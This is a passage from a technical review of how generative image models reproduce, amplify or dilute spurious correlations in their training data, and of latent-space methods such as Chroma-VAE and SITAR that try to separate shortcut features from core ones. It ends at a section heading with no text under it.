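In this study, a factor is "rare" if it is concentrated in one class. The researchers tested the extreme case, in which class and factor were perfectly linked and the minority groups were empty. In one dataset, every handwritten 1 was green and every other digit was red. In another, of cars photographed by surveillance cameras, every Volkswagen was white and every Toyota was black, so neither colour was uncommon.

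The digit experiments used five factors in turn: colour, fractures in the stroke, thinning, thickening and swelling. Each factor belonged to the digit 1 in one experiment and to the digit 2 in another. The researchers also trained each type of model on a balanced version of the data, in which half the pictures in every class had the factor. No model received labels. The researchers generated 1,000 pictures with each trained model, and classifiers trained on the balanced data identified the class and the factor in each picture.

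A model "memorises" a factor, in their terms, if it reproduces it only in the class where it appeared in training. It "learns" the factor if it applies it to every class about as often as the model trained on balanced data does. Their test compares the two proportions for each class:

z = (P_skewed − P_balanced) / √(P_balanced × (1 − P_balanced) / 1,000)

A difference too small to be statistically significant counts as learning. Memorising here means what this report calls reproducing the correlation, not copying individual pictures, so a model that fitted the skewed data perfectly would memorise every factor. The researchers acknowledge that generative models can replicate their training distribution, but explain that they were looking for the ability to treat the factor as separate from the class.

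The models mostly memorised the spurious correlations. After training on green 1s, the GAN made 87% of its 1s green but only about 1% of its other digits. The GAN trained on balanced data made 35% of its 1s green. Each model family has 100 comparisons, covering five factors, two chosen digits and ten classes. By the published z-scores, the difference was not significant in 21 of them for the variational autoencoder, 9 for the GAN and 1 for the diffusion model. The researchers conclude that GANs and diffusion models tend to memorise more than variational autoencoders.

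The counts are weaker evidence for that ranking than they appear. Twelve of the variational autoencoder's 21 cases involve fractures, small breaks in the stroke that a blurry picture might not show clearly enough for a classifier to detect. In the experiment with green 1s, the variational autoencoder also made fewer green 1s than its balanced counterpart. It had partly lost the green, even though every 1 in its training data was green, and had not spread it to other digits.

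The car results are raw counts, so we can calculate the correlation directly. The last column gives the share of generated cars whose combination of make and colour never occurred in training.

| Model | White Volkswagen | Black Volkswagen | Black Toyota | White Toyota | Unseen combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 397 | 161 | 336 | 106 | 26.7% |
| GAN | 425 | 153 | 334 | 88 | 24.1% |
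| Diffusion model | 204 | 153 | 605 | 38 | 19.1% |

The correlation between make and colour was 1 in the training data. In the samples it was 0.47 for the variational autoencoder, 0.52 for the GAN and 0.57 for the diffusion model, so all three appear to have weakened it considerably.

Much of this may be labelling error. A generated car with a combination seen in training appears to have an unseen one whenever exactly one of the two classifiers mislabels it. The researchers report that every classifier was more than 92% accurate on real test pictures and lost about 5 points on generated ones. If both classifiers were 92% accurate and made independent errors, 15% of cars would appear in unseen combinations even if the model had reproduced the link perfectly. At 87% accuracy, 23% would. Labelling error could also explain the differences between families, since the diffusion model made the clearest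 pictures, which were probably the easiest to classify. The gap between the GAN and the variational autoencoder is also within sampling error. The car experiment is therefore good evidence that all three families kept most of the link, but poor evidence of how much they loosened it.

The researchers also found a clue to how GANs pick up such links. They measured the discriminator's loss on real pictures from a balanced set. The loss was similar for green and red digits when the discriminator had been trained on balanced data, but differed between the colours when it had been trained on the skewed data. The discriminator trained on skewed data had learned to use colour when judging whether a digit was real, much as a classifier uses a shortcut.

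To weaken this effect, they penalised the size of the discriminator's outputs for the first 80 of 200 rounds of training, a technique called spectral decoupling. This narrowed the gap between the losses for the two colours and generally reduced the z-scores for digits. It didn't help with the cars, where the share of unseen combinations fell from 24.1% to 19.6%. The researchers link memorisation to "gradient starvation", in which the strongest correlations take up most of the training signal. That may be how the models came to memorise, but no flaw in training is needed to explain the result, because the skewed data contain only the memorised combinations.

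### New combinations on request

The number of combinations in the training data also matters for diffusion models, as Zhao and colleagues found for older models. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) trained models on only a fraction of the possible combinations of two visual skills, with each value of each skill appearing at least once. Adding new combinations to the training data improved the generation of unseen ones more than adding more pictures of the same combinations did.

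*When Do Diffusion Models learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (2026) varied the number of missing combinations and the size of the dataset. Accuracy on unseen combinations fell as the number of missing combinations rose, most sharply for spatial relations between objects. More data helped, unlike in the 2018 experiments. The paper attributes the more optimistic results of earlier diffusion studies partly to their use of single objects with continuous attributes, which cover the possible combinations densely.

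The type of model may matter too. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025) compared MaskGIT, which generates discrete codes, with three generators that use continuous values. It trained them on simple shapes with three two-valued factors and held back some combinations, including ones that differed from every training example in two factors. Its subtitle, "The Importance of Continuous Training Objectives", gives the conclusion.

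These experiments test whether a model can produce a particular combination of features on request, not how often it does so unprompted. A model might draw a good cow on sand when asked and still put nearly all its other cows on grass. Success in these tests shows that a model can separate the features, but not that the correlation is weaker in its ordinary samples than in its training data.

### Attribute frequencies in faces and clothes

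Larger models trained on photographs preserve the frequency of single attributes fairly well. In *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained diffusion models on more than 200,000 celebrity faces and on a large collection of fashion pictures. They also trained a BigGAN, a large convolutional GAN, on the faces. They generated 10,000 pictures at a time, without text prompts or class labels. They used the same classifier to label the generated pictures and a held-out set of real ones, so that its errors would largely cancel.

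For attributes that are clearly present or absent, the diffusion model's average shift in frequency was as low as 0.71 percentage points for faces and 0.98 for clothes. For attributes that lie on a spectrum, the lowest averages were 3.25 points for faces and 4.73 for clothes. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the classifier's decision boundary. When many pictures lie close to it, a slight change in the generated pictures moves many of them across.

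BigGAN shifted the frequencies more than the large diffusion model did, although the two scored about the same on image quality. A small diffusion model also shifted them much more than the large one, though its images were only slightly worse. Accurate frequencies are therefore not guaranteed by a good quality score or by the choice of model family.

The measure cannot detect changes in confounding because it compares one attribute at a time. A model that paired animals and ground at random would still generate 50% cows and 50% grass, so it would show no shift even though it had lost the correlation. A model that kept those proportions but never put a cow on sand would also show no shift. The measure also averages absolute differences, so it doesn't show whether an attribute became more or less common. The results make large distortions of single features unlikely, but they don't show whether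 the correlations between features changed.

### Sampler settings

Zhang and colleagues avoided guidance, a common technique for making samples follow a label or prompt more closely, because they expected it to affect the proportions. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026) tested guidance and other settings of the sampler, the procedure a trained diffusion model uses to turn noise into a picture. For each trained model, they changed only the sampler and measured the share of generated pictures in the majority groups, which is 90% for the cow table.

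Some experiments used models trained on handwritten digits with coloured backgrounds, and the share of digits on their usual colour varied from 70% to 99.5%. Others used a set of faces in which most of the young people are women and most of the old people are men. The share of faces that fit this pattern is 95% in the dataset's description but 99.5% in some of the plots. Stable Diffusion 2.1, a public text-to-image model, was also tested with the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer".

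Guidance had the expected effect. At each step, the model predicts a direction that makes the picture more probable given the label, and another that makes it more probable in general. With a guidance scale of *w*, the sampler follows

(1 + *w*) × direction given the label − *w* × general direction

The same trained model could weaken or strengthen the correlation, depending on the sampling settings. The majority share fell below its value in the training data with weak guidance and few sampling steps, and rose above that value with strong guidance.

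The cow table helps explain why guidance would do this. The formula roughly multiplies the probability of each picture by p(label | picture) raised to the power *w*. Early in sampling, noise hides the animal's shape but may leave the colour of the ground visible, so the model can only recognise "cow" from the ground, with a probability of 0.9 on grass and 0.1 on sand. Setting *w* = 1 then raises the odds that a cow is on grass from 9:1 to 81:1, or the probability from 90% to 98.8%. If the shape were clear throughout, the probability of "cow" would be 1 on either ground and the odds would stay at 9:1. This is only an approximation, since guided sampling doesn't draw exactly from the multiplied distribution, but it suggests that guidance amplifies a spurious feature to the extent that the model relies on it to recognise the label.

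The number of sampling steps also affected the majority share. When the share in the training digits was 90%, using few steps produced a lower share and using many steps produced a higher one. In one experiment, changing only the number of steps moved the share from 46% to 74%, with little visible change in the quality of the digits. This shows that the sampler can have a strong influence, but it is unclear whether 74% exceeded the share in the training data, because the paper's text and captions disagree about how biased those data were.

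Roos and colleagues varied the number of steps in Stable Diffusion from 6 to 250. The share of men among the generated lawyers rose with the number of steps, from 94.9% to 98.7%, so the share of women fell by about three quarters. A score for picture quality stopped improving well before the share of men stopped rising. Roos and colleagues didn't estimate the share of men among lawyers in Stable Diffusion's training data, so they don't claim that the model amplified it.

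The effect of the number of sampling steps varied across experiments. In the models trained on digits, it made a difference only if the sampler added fresh noise during sampling, and more noise increased the majority share. In Stable Diffusion, it made a difference even without added noise. In the experiments on faces, changing the number of steps in the standard sampler did not amplify the correlation.

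The timing of the noise also mattered. On a scale that starts at 80 and ends near 0, noise added above 40 or below 5 had almost no effect on the digits. The background colour became recognisable at about 15, while the picture was still very noisy. Roos and colleagues hypothesise that most paths from noise to picture lead to majority pictures, so a random push in the middle of the process is more likely to move a sample onto such a path than off it. In theory, a perfectly trained network sampled in enough steps would give the same proportions with or without added noise, so the dependence on noise also suggests errors in what the network learned.

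These results complicate any claim that a diffusion model "has" a certain correlation, because an experiment that reports amplification at one setting might have found dilution at another. Roos and colleagues argue that the distribution a model has learned is the one it would produce with a very large number of sampling steps, but people who use the model get the distribution that their own settings produce.

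### Amplification in text-to-image systems

*Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), a survey of bias in such systems, reports a widely cited example of amplification. In a 2024 study by Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, the prompt "engineer" produced about 10% women, although women made up 25% of the corresponding training pictures.

Roos and colleagues, summarizing the same study, attribute much of the apparent amplification to a mismatch between the detailed captions in the training data and the short, gender-neutral prompts in the test. Correcting for the mismatch removed much of the effect, but not all of it.

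A model can seem to amplify a bias that it has only copied. Suppose 100 training pictures show engineers and 25 of them are women. The captions of 17 of these women mention their gender, while the captions of the other 8 women and all 75 men just say "engineer". Women then make up 25% of the engineers but only 8 out of 83, or about 10%, of the pictures captioned just "engineer". A model that perfectly reproduced the link between captions and pictures would therefore generate about 10% women for the prompt "engineer".

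The choice of comparison pictures matters for the same reason. Zhang and colleagues describe two studies that compared Stable Diffusion with its training data and reached different conclusions. One selected training pictures by their similarity to the prompt and reported amplification. The other selected them by keywords in the captions and attributed the shift mainly to differences between captions and prompts.

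Text-to-image models also link animals with backgrounds. In *Balancing Act* (2024), Stable Diffusion mostly drew crows on land and ducks on water when given the prompts "a photo of a crow" and "a photo of a duck". With an added method that steers the proportions during sampling, it drew equal numbers on each background. The model could therefore draw the less common combinations but rarely did so by default. Since the paper doesn't compare the output with the backgrounds of crows and ducks in the training data, the example doesn't show whether the model reproduced a correlation in that data or amplified it.

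An experiment on the Waterbirds dataset comes closer to the cow table. Waterbirds was made by pasting photographed birds onto new backgrounds, with most waterbirds on water and most landbirds on land, so the true proportions are known. Ciranni and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion model on it and had people label the generated pictures, which avoids the errors of an automatic classifier. According to Roos and colleagues, the model amplified the link between bird and background. This result may depend on the sampler settings, since they affected results on other datasets.

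### Rare classes during training

Stopping training earlier or later can also affect minority groups. In *The Interplay of Data Structure and Imbalance in the Learning Dynamics*, Nicoletti, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied this with a simplified diffusion model whose training they could analyse mathematically. The data were a mixture of normal distributions, one for each class, and the network had a fixed random first layer and a trainable second layer.

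One result concerns the moment during generation when a class becomes distinguishable from the noise. For pictures with *N* pixel values, this happens at a diffusion time of about ½ log *N* for every class that makes up a fixed share of the data. If a class is so rare that its share is only *N* to the power −*a*, with *a* between 0 and 1, the time is about

((1 − *a*) / 2) × log *N*

Generation runs from large times down to zero, so a smaller value means the class appears later. For a small colour photograph with 3,072 values, common classes would appear at a time of about 4.0. A class with a share of 1.8%, for which *a* = 0.5, would appear at about 2.0. Both figures leave out constants, which may be large for pictures this small.

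By that time, a sample may already be turning into a majority picture. This would fit Roos and colleagues' observation that the background colour settles early, but Nicoletti and colleagues did not measure how often each class appeared in the samples.

Diffusion models can also learn some classes sooner than others. A model usually learns the general distribution of the data first and, if training continues long enough, ends up copying individual training pictures. Nicoletti and colleagues call this second stage memorisation, using the word differently from the Edinburgh researchers. In Nicoletti's analysis, the timing of both stages depends mostly on the variance within a class, and classes with more varied pictures reach both sooner. Rarity matters less, but it makes the model learn a class later and copy its pictures sooner. Changing the class proportions to close the timing gap between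 classes at one stage therefore widens it at the other.

They tested the theory on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothing. They paired sneakers, the class with the least variation, with each of the nine other classes, and trained on 8,000 pictures in which 25%, 50% or 75% were sneakers. They counted a generated picture as a copy if its distance to the nearest training picture was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. In the pairs they examined in detail, the model began copying the more varied class before the sneakers. Increasing the more varied class's share of the data generally narrowed this gap, as the theory predicts.

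If a cow on sand behaves like a small class, a model might generate it at the right frequency but only by repeating the few examples it has seen. Counting animals and backgrounds would not reveal this repetition. Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues (2026) give a reason to doubt this prediction in *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples*. They trained diffusion models on strings of symbols built by hierarchical rules and found that the models memorised strings made of common parts before strings with unusual parts, even when every string in the training data was unique. The two studies look at different kinds of rarity, and a cow on sand fits neither exactly because it combines two common parts in an uncommon way.

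### Evidence by family

The next table counts the experiments above that compare correlations or combinations of features in the generated samples with those in the training data. It leaves out studies of single attributes and tests in which the model is asked for a particular combination.

| Family | Reproduction | Amplification | Dilution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAN | Two studies, with few combinations | No study | Two studies: many combinations; cars, with possible labelling errors |
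| Variational autoencoder | Two studies, with few combinations | No study | Two studies: many combinations; cars, with possible labelling errors |
| Diffusion model | One study, with few combinations | Three studies: digits and faces; birds; occupations | Two studies: weak guidance or few steps; cars, with possible labelling errors |

The two studies of GANs and variational autoencoders are by Zhao and colleagues and by the Edinburgh researchers. The Edinburgh study is also the only source for the table's cell on reproduction by diffusion models. In the cell on amplification by diffusion models, the evidence on occupations is the amplification that remained after the correction for captions.

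The cells are empty because of how the experiments were designed. In the Edinburgh data the link between class and factor was already complete, so no model could have strengthened it. Zhao and colleagues made all their chosen combinations of circles and digits equally common, and in their pictures of solids the restricted pair had no minority colours for a model to drop. Neither study could have detected a GAN or a variational autoencoder that turned a 90% correlation into a 97% one. Detecting that would require training both kinds of model on data like the cow table, with small but non-empty minority groups, and counting the minority pictures they generate.

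## Experiments on what Gaussian latent spaces encode

A latent space that encodes cows and grass separately would help anyone who wants to change the ground without changing the animal, or to train a classifier that uses only the animal. Counting cows and grass in a model's samples doesn't show whether its latent space separates them. Most of the evidence comes from variational autoencoders with a Gaussian prior. Their latent variables tend to mix features that are strongly correlated in the training data, and classifiers trained on those variables tend to use the spurious feature.

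### Size and viewing angle in shared variables

The largest experiment, first posted in 2020, is by Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2021), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*. They used simple pictures whose factors are all known, such as the size of an object and the angle of view. In each dataset they correlated one pair of factors and drew the others uniformly at random. The pair followed the distribution

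p(c₁, c₂) ∝ exp(−(c₁ − αc₂)² / 2σ²)

Here c₁ and c₂ are the values of the two factors, and α puts them on the same scale. The parameter σ sets how far a picture's values can fall from the line along which both factors rise together, so a smaller σ means a stronger correlation. They set σ to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7 of the factors' range, and also trained on uncorrelated data. If both factors were continuous, these settings would give correlation coefficients of about 0.77, 0.40 and 0.16, the first of which is close to the 0.8 in the cow table.

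They trained six kinds of variational autoencoder, all designed to give each factor its own latent variable. They trained each kind with six settings and five random seeds, making 180 models for each combination of dataset and correlation strength, and 2,880 in total.

At σ = 0.2, even the model with the highest DCI score among the 180 for size and angle failed to separate the two. The DCI score is high when each latent variable carries information about only one factor. In this model, one latent variable changed size and angle together along the line of correlation, and another changed them across that line, over roughly the narrow range found in the training data. The linear Gaussian model of the cow table has the same two directions.

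To check whether this was typical, they scored how hard it is to separate two factors in the latent space and averaged the scores over models. The last column gives the median score for uncorrelated pairs of factors in the same datasets.

| Correlated pair | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | No correlation | Other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object size and viewing angle | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.08–0.09 |
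| Orientation and horizontal position | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Two movements of a robot arm | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15–0.16 |

Mixing increased with the correlation in all three datasets, but the increase was large only for size and angle. Standard scores that average over all factors did not reveal the problem, because most pairs remained well separated.

Träuble and colleagues also prove in general that a model with an independent prior can match correlated data only by mixing the factors, as the cow table illustrated. The six methods try to separate factors by making the latent variables more independent, but this hinders separation when the factors are correlated.

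### Combinations outside the training data

The same model still correctly encoded and reconstructed large objects at small viewing angles, a combination with effectively zero probability in the training data. In its latent space, pictures with the same object size lay along one set of lines and pictures with the same angle along another, with both sets tilted relative to the latent axes. The unseen pictures were encoded near where these lines would meet if extended beyond the training data. Changing the other latent variables at these points had the usual effects.

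A latent space can therefore mix two features and still have a place for every combination of them. The mixing resembles a rotation of the axes, so recovering either feature requires both variables. (Discrete codes have no axes to rotate, so the question takes a different form for them.)

Reconstructing a picture is easier than generating it unprompted, because the decoder receives latent values that the encoder computed from that picture. The unseen combinations lie outside the region of the latent space that the training pictures fill, so the model should rarely produce them in ordinary sampling.

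This evidence comes mainly from one model, which Träuble and colleagues chose because it had separated all the uncorrelated factors well. They found similar patterns in other models, including some where the correlated factors had no natural order, such as colours. They leave open whether the results extend to high-resolution images.

### Remedies that use labels or pairs of pictures

Both features can be recovered from the mixed variables, so a small number of labels can undo much of the mixing after training. Träuble and colleagues identified the two latent variables that carried the correlated factors, then fitted a linear regression from them to the true values. With 100 labelled pictures, the score for size and angle fell from 0.38 to 0.17 at σ = 0.2, and from 0.26 to 0.10 at σ = 0.4. Using 10,000 labels barely improved these scores. The linear correction fails when the correlation is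 spread over more than two variables or when a factor has no natural order, but a small neural network can help in those cases.

The other remedy, weak supervision, changes the training by giving the model pairs of pictures that differ in a single factor, without labelling which factor changed. The model compares the encoder's outputs for the two pictures to estimate which latent variables differ, then averages the outputs for the remaining variables so that both pictures share them. This favours a latent space in which changing one factor moves one variable.

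The pairs preserved the correlation. When the object's size changed, the new size was drawn from those common at that viewing angle, so the change was usually small. A similar procedure for the cow table would keep the cow and draw the ground twice from the usual proportions for cows. The same cow would appear once on grass and once on sand in 18% of pairs. Such a pair shows that the ground can change while the animal stays the same, which unpaired pictures cannot show.

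With these pairs, models often reached a perfect DCI score at every correlation strength. The pairs can be hard to obtain, however. Neighbouring video frames can supply them, since much of a scene stays the same from one frame to the next, but Träuble and colleagues note that it may be impossible to vary a sensitive attribute, such as a person's sex or race, while keeping everything else fixed.

### Independence within each group

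Labeling every feature does not solve the problem if training still requires the latent variables to be independent. Funke, Vicol and colleagues (2021) prove in *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* that when two features are correlated, making the corresponding parts of the latent space independent must remove information about at least one of them.

If one part of a latent space records the animal perfectly and another records the ground perfectly, the two parts have a correlation of 0.8, the same as the animals and the ground. The parts are independent if the second instead records only whether the ground is usual for the animal, as in the deep decoder described earlier. The second part alone then gives no information about the ground, because grass appears in half of the pictures with usual ground and half of those with unusual ground.

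Funke and colleagues propose requiring independence only among pictures that share a feature:

I(z₁; z₂ | s₁) = 0 and I(z₁; z₂ | s₂) = 0

Here s₁ and s₂ are the true features, z₁ and z₂ are the parts of the latent space that encode them, and I is mutual information. Among cows, for example, the animal part must give no information about the ground part. A perfectly separated latent space meets this condition because its animal part is the same for every cow. If the animal part also encoded some information about the ground, it would differ between cows on grass and cows on sand, and the model would not meet the condition.

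They compared the objectives on a linear problem with an exact solution. Two quantities have a correlation of 0.8 in training, and the model estimates each from two noisy measurements, one per quantity. The table gives the share of variance the estimates explain and the weight each estimate puts on the measurement of the other quantity.

| Training objective | Correlation 0.8 | Correlation 0 | Weight on the other measurement |
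|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error only | 91.9% | 87.6% | 0.14 |
| With independence | 69.8% | 65.0% | −0.46 |
| With conditional independence | 90.9% | 90.9% | 0 |

The ordinary solution uses the second measurement to compensate for noise in the first, which helps only while the correlation holds. Requiring full independence makes the estimates much worse whether or not the correlation holds. Requiring only conditional independence makes them one percentage point worse in training but more than three points better when the correlation disappears.

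For pictures, they enforced conditional independence with a GAN-style discriminator. The discriminator is trained to distinguish real latent vectors from ones made by swapping parts between pictures that share a feature, and the encoder learns to make the two kinds indistinguishable. In one test, they selected celebrity faces so that most men smiled and most women didn't, with a correlation of 0.8. The ordinary classifier failed on 49% of the men who weren't smiling, while the classifier with conditional independence failed on 25%.

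Funke and colleagues did not use variational autoencoders in these experiments because the standard objective pushes all latent variables towards independence, which conflicts with their own objective. Their method requires someone to name the features, label at least some examples and decide which correlation to ignore.

Dunion, McInroe and colleagues (2023), in *Conditional Mutual Information for Disentangled Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated robots to move using camera images in which an object's colour was correlated with properties such as joint position. Their method needs no feature labels because it conditions on the previous value of a latent variable and the previous action instead of the true feature. It therefore requires sequential data and can't be used on a collection of unrelated photographs. When the correlation changed, the method earned 77% more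 reward on average than the algorithm it extended.

### Recent methods for correlated factors

Some newer variational methods relax the independence requirement. *A Revisit of Total Correlation in Disentangled Variational Auto-Encoder with Partial Disentanglement* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) requires independence only between groups of latent variables. If the animal and the ground shared a group, the model could represent their correlation without penalty, but nothing would make it separate them within the group. In *Variational Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Slavutsky, Beker and colleagues (2025) separate what is common to all conditions, such as different patients or treatments, from what is specific to each. They criticise earlier methods for assuming forms of independence that don't match how the data arose.

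*Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) drops the independence penalty and instead trains a model so that recombining parts of its latent representations gives valid results. On the same kind of 3D scenes as the size-and-angle experiment, correlating one to three pairs of factors lowered the DCI score from 0.84 to about 0.80, a drop within the variation between the three training runs. But the score averages over all factors, so it could miss mixing within the correlated pairs, as happened in the earlier experiments.

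*Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2026) proves a stronger claim, that a model can recover continuous factors from the data alone even when the factors are correlated. The proof has two main conditions. First, each factor must change the picture in a direction at right angles to the changes made by the others, which is roughly true of two factors that affect different pixels. Second, every combination of factor values must be possible, however rare.

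The result is compatible with the theorem of Locatello and colleagues because their theorem allows any decoder, while the right-angle condition rules out most of the alternative decoders that make the factors unrecoverable in their proof. The second condition shows why even small minority groups matter. By analogy, the cow table satisfies this condition because 5% of the pictures show cows on sand and 5% show camels on grass. The condition would fail if every cow stood on grass and every camel on sand.

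Simon and colleagues tested the theory with normalizing flows, generative models that transform a simple distribution through invertible steps. They trained 720 flows on artificial data with three, six or nine factors, and all of them fitted the data about equally well. The ordinary flows did not recover the factors, but those penalized for breaking the right-angle condition often recovered them almost perfectly, whether or not the factors were correlated. When the factors were correlated, the flows also learned a prior over the factors, so they could represent the correlation without mixing the factors. The artificial data met the theory's conditions by design, so the experiment does not show how often photographs meet them.

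The theory also explains why Gaussian variational autoencoders can separate independent factors but struggle with correlated ones. Their encoder adds independent noise to each latent variable, which encourages the variables to change the image in directions at right angles to each other. When Simon and colleagues replaced this noise with a more flexible distribution, the average DCI score on 3D scenes fell from 0.53 to 0.18. But when the factors are correlated, the standard prior still favours latent variables that mix them.

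### Classifiers trained on the latent space

*Chroma-VAE* (Yang, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a classifier built on a variational autoencoder avoids shortcuts. The experiment used ColoredMNIST, a set of coloured handwritten digits introduced by Arjovsky and colleagues. The digits 0 to 4 form one class and 5 to 9 the other, but a random 25% of the labels are wrong, so a classifier that uses only the digit's shape can score at most 75%. Each digit is red or green, and its colour matches the label in 90% of the training pictures but only 10% of those in the reversed test.

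| Classifier | Colour matches label in 90% | Colour matches label in 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 87.8% | 17.8% |
| Variational autoencoder and classifier, trained together | 89.0% | 13.2% |
| Classifier on the latent space of an autoencoder trained without labels | 89.7% | 11.4% |
| Ordinary classifier, black-and-white digits | 60.8% | 65.6% |
| Chroma-VAE, first part of the latent space | 89.0% | 14.5% |
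| Chroma-VAE, second part of the latent space | 72.5% | 72.4% |

A classifier that used only colour would score 90% and 10%. The classifier on the latent space of the autoencoder trained without labels came closest to these scores. That autoencoder had learned to reconstruct the whole digit, but the classifier still relied on colour.

When shape and colour indicate different labels, the label indicated by colour is three times as likely in the training data, with odds of (0.9 × 0.25) to (0.1 × 0.75). A perfect model of the training distribution would therefore follow the colour every time and also score 90% and 10%, so the failure does not mean that the autoencoder exaggerated the correlation. But the experiment refutes the hope, reported by Geirhos and colleagues, that modelling the whole input would be enough to avoid shortcuts. Later experiments with larger generative classifiers have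 given conflicting results.

### How Chroma-VAE isolates a shortcut

Chroma-VAE is based on the observation that a network can often store a shortcut using very little information. Yang and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise blond hair in celebrity photographs after adding a small blue square to 90% of the blond people's pictures. They then trained a decoder to rebuild the photographs from the classifier's hidden layer. The blue square came out sharp, but the faces were poor likenesses. The classifier relied more on the square as they made the hidden layer smaller.

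Their method splits the latent space into two parts, which had 8 and 24 variables for ColoredMNIST. The decoder rebuilds the picture from both parts, but the classifier receives only the first, so the label loss shapes only that part. The easiest way to lower this loss is to encode the colour in the first part. The decoder also needs information about the rest of the picture, most of which goes into the second part. After training, they discard the classifier, freeze the encoder and train a new classifier on the second part.

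To check that the latent values separated colour from digit, the researchers kept one part of a picture's latent values, replaced the other with random noise and decoded the result. Keeping the first part preserved the colour while the digit varied, and keeping the second did the reverse.

The new classifier scored 72.5% on the training distribution and 72.4% on the reversed test, close to the 75% limit. It outperformed the classifier trained on black-and-white digits, which could not use colour. Some of the gain must therefore come from something other than removing colour, perhaps the type of classifier.

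In the reversed test on the photographs with blue squares, everyone except the blond people had the square. The ordinary classifier scored 4.5%, and a generative classifier with a separate model for each class scored 4.0%. Chroma-VAE scored 87.2%, compared with 92.1% for a classifier that had never seen the squares. Yang and colleagues attribute this gap to useful information that went into the first part along with the square.

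The method does not need training examples from minority groups. In another test of recognising blond hair, this time with gender as the spurious feature, Yang and colleagues removed both minority groups from the training data. Worst-group accuracy was 54.4% for Chroma-VAE and 29.4% for the ordinary classifier. The researchers expect the method to work better as the correlation becomes stronger, because the shortcut is then more useful for predicting the label.

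The chest X-ray experiment was less successful. Yang and colleagues combined 20,000 images from two collections so that 90% of the images from one showed no pneumonia and 90% from the other did. A classifier could therefore use marks left by each hospital's equipment as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia. Chroma-VAE raised worst-group accuracy from 10.3% to 57.8%, but average accuracy fell from 85.0% to 59.9%. Random guessing would score about 50% on both measures, so the classifier had lost most of its ability to detect pneumonia along with the shortcut. Yang and colleagues explain that the autoencoder modelled the X-rays imperfectly, so the second part of the latent space did not encode some signs of disease.

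### The effect of a heavier prior

The standard way to encourage separate latent variables is to multiply the penalty for departing from the Gaussian prior by a number β greater than 1. For Chroma-VAE, accuracy on the reversed test fell as β rose, from 72.4% at β = 1 to 70.3% at 5, 62.8% at 10 and 49.4% at 100.

Yang and colleagues suggest that the correlation between the features is the cause. The label depends on the digit, and the colour depends on the label, so colour and digit class match in 70% of the training pictures. A heavier penalty makes the latent variables more independent, and independent variables cannot separate correlated features.

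The accuracies in the training distribution were almost the same as in the reversed test, at 69.8%, 63.1% and 50.6% for the three higher values of β. If colour had leaked into the second part and the new classifier had relied on it, the classifier would have done much better in the training distribution than in the reversed test. The classifier must therefore have had less information about the digit. That information may have moved into the first part along with the colour, as the suggested explanation would imply. Alternatively, the heavier penalty may have removed it from the latent space, because the penalty limits how much information the latent variables can hold. This seems more likely at β = 100, where accuracy was no better than chance.

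### Backgrounds that take many variables to describe

A blue square or a single colour takes little information to store, but a landscape takes much more. Yang and colleagues named this as a limit of their method, Chroma-VAE, and gave the Waterbirds backgrounds as an example. In *Shortcut Invariance*, Pal, Varshney and Rai (2025) later tested Chroma-VAE on Waterbirds after removing the minority groups from the training data, which is the closest test to cows on grass. Its worst-group accuracy was 11.2%, below the ordinary classifier's 23.9%.

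The autoencoder also did worse than an ordinary classifier at finding tumours in tissue images. At hospitals outside the training data, it scored 74.5% and the classifier 81.6%. The gap was wider at hospitals in the training data, where the scores were 82.6% and 95.6%, so the autoencoder had probably lost useful detail, as with the X-rays.

Pal and colleagues also report that much of Chroma-VAE's success depends on the final classifier. The best result on ColoredMNIST came from a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a picture the most common label among the most similar training pictures. When they replaced it with logistic regression or a small neural network, most of the robustness disappeared. They attribute this to the second part still containing the shortcut on a smaller scale. If colour differences are a tenth the size of shape differences, they barely affect which pictures are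 nearest neighbours, but a linear classifier such as logistic regression can multiply the colour value by ten and rely on it as before.

Their own method, SITAR, leaves the shortcut in the latent space and makes the classifier less sensitive to it. It measures each latent variable's correlation with the label, then adds the most noise to the most correlated variables during training. On their version of ColoredMNIST, SITAR scored about 70% in the reversed test even when colour had matched the label in every training picture. On Waterbirds without minority groups, its worst-group accuracy was 31.0%, better than the other methods they tested but still low.

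SITAR failed when β was well below 1, because the colour then spread over many latent variables and none stood out. Chroma-VAE had scored 71.2% at β = 0.5. Its label loss draws the colour into a part of the latent space chosen in advance, so it does not need to find the variable that holds the colour.

SITAR also assumes that the shortcut predicts the label better than the core feature. That is true of ColoredMNIST, where the colour matches the label in 90% of pictures and the digit's shape in 75%. In the cow table, however, the shape always matches the label, but the ground matches it in only 90% of pictures. If the latent space captured both features accurately, SITAR would add the most noise to the animal's shape.

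## Experiments on discrete codes and prototypes

A model that builds pictures from a fixed list of prototypes cannot record every patch of grass. One argument holds that it must therefore use its prototypes for what many pictures share, such as the shape of a cow, and omit incidental detail. The opposing argument is that training places each prototype at the average of the pictures it represents. If nine in ten cows stand on grass, the average picture shows something close to grass under the cow, so the confounder becomes part of the prototype.

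No published experiment appears to have trained all three families on the same confounded dataset, so the evidence comes from comparisons using either pictures whose features vary independently or ordinary photographs with uncontrolled correlations. These comparisons still help separate the effect of discreteness from the effects of codebook size, the number of codes per picture and the prior over codes.

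### How much a codebook can hold

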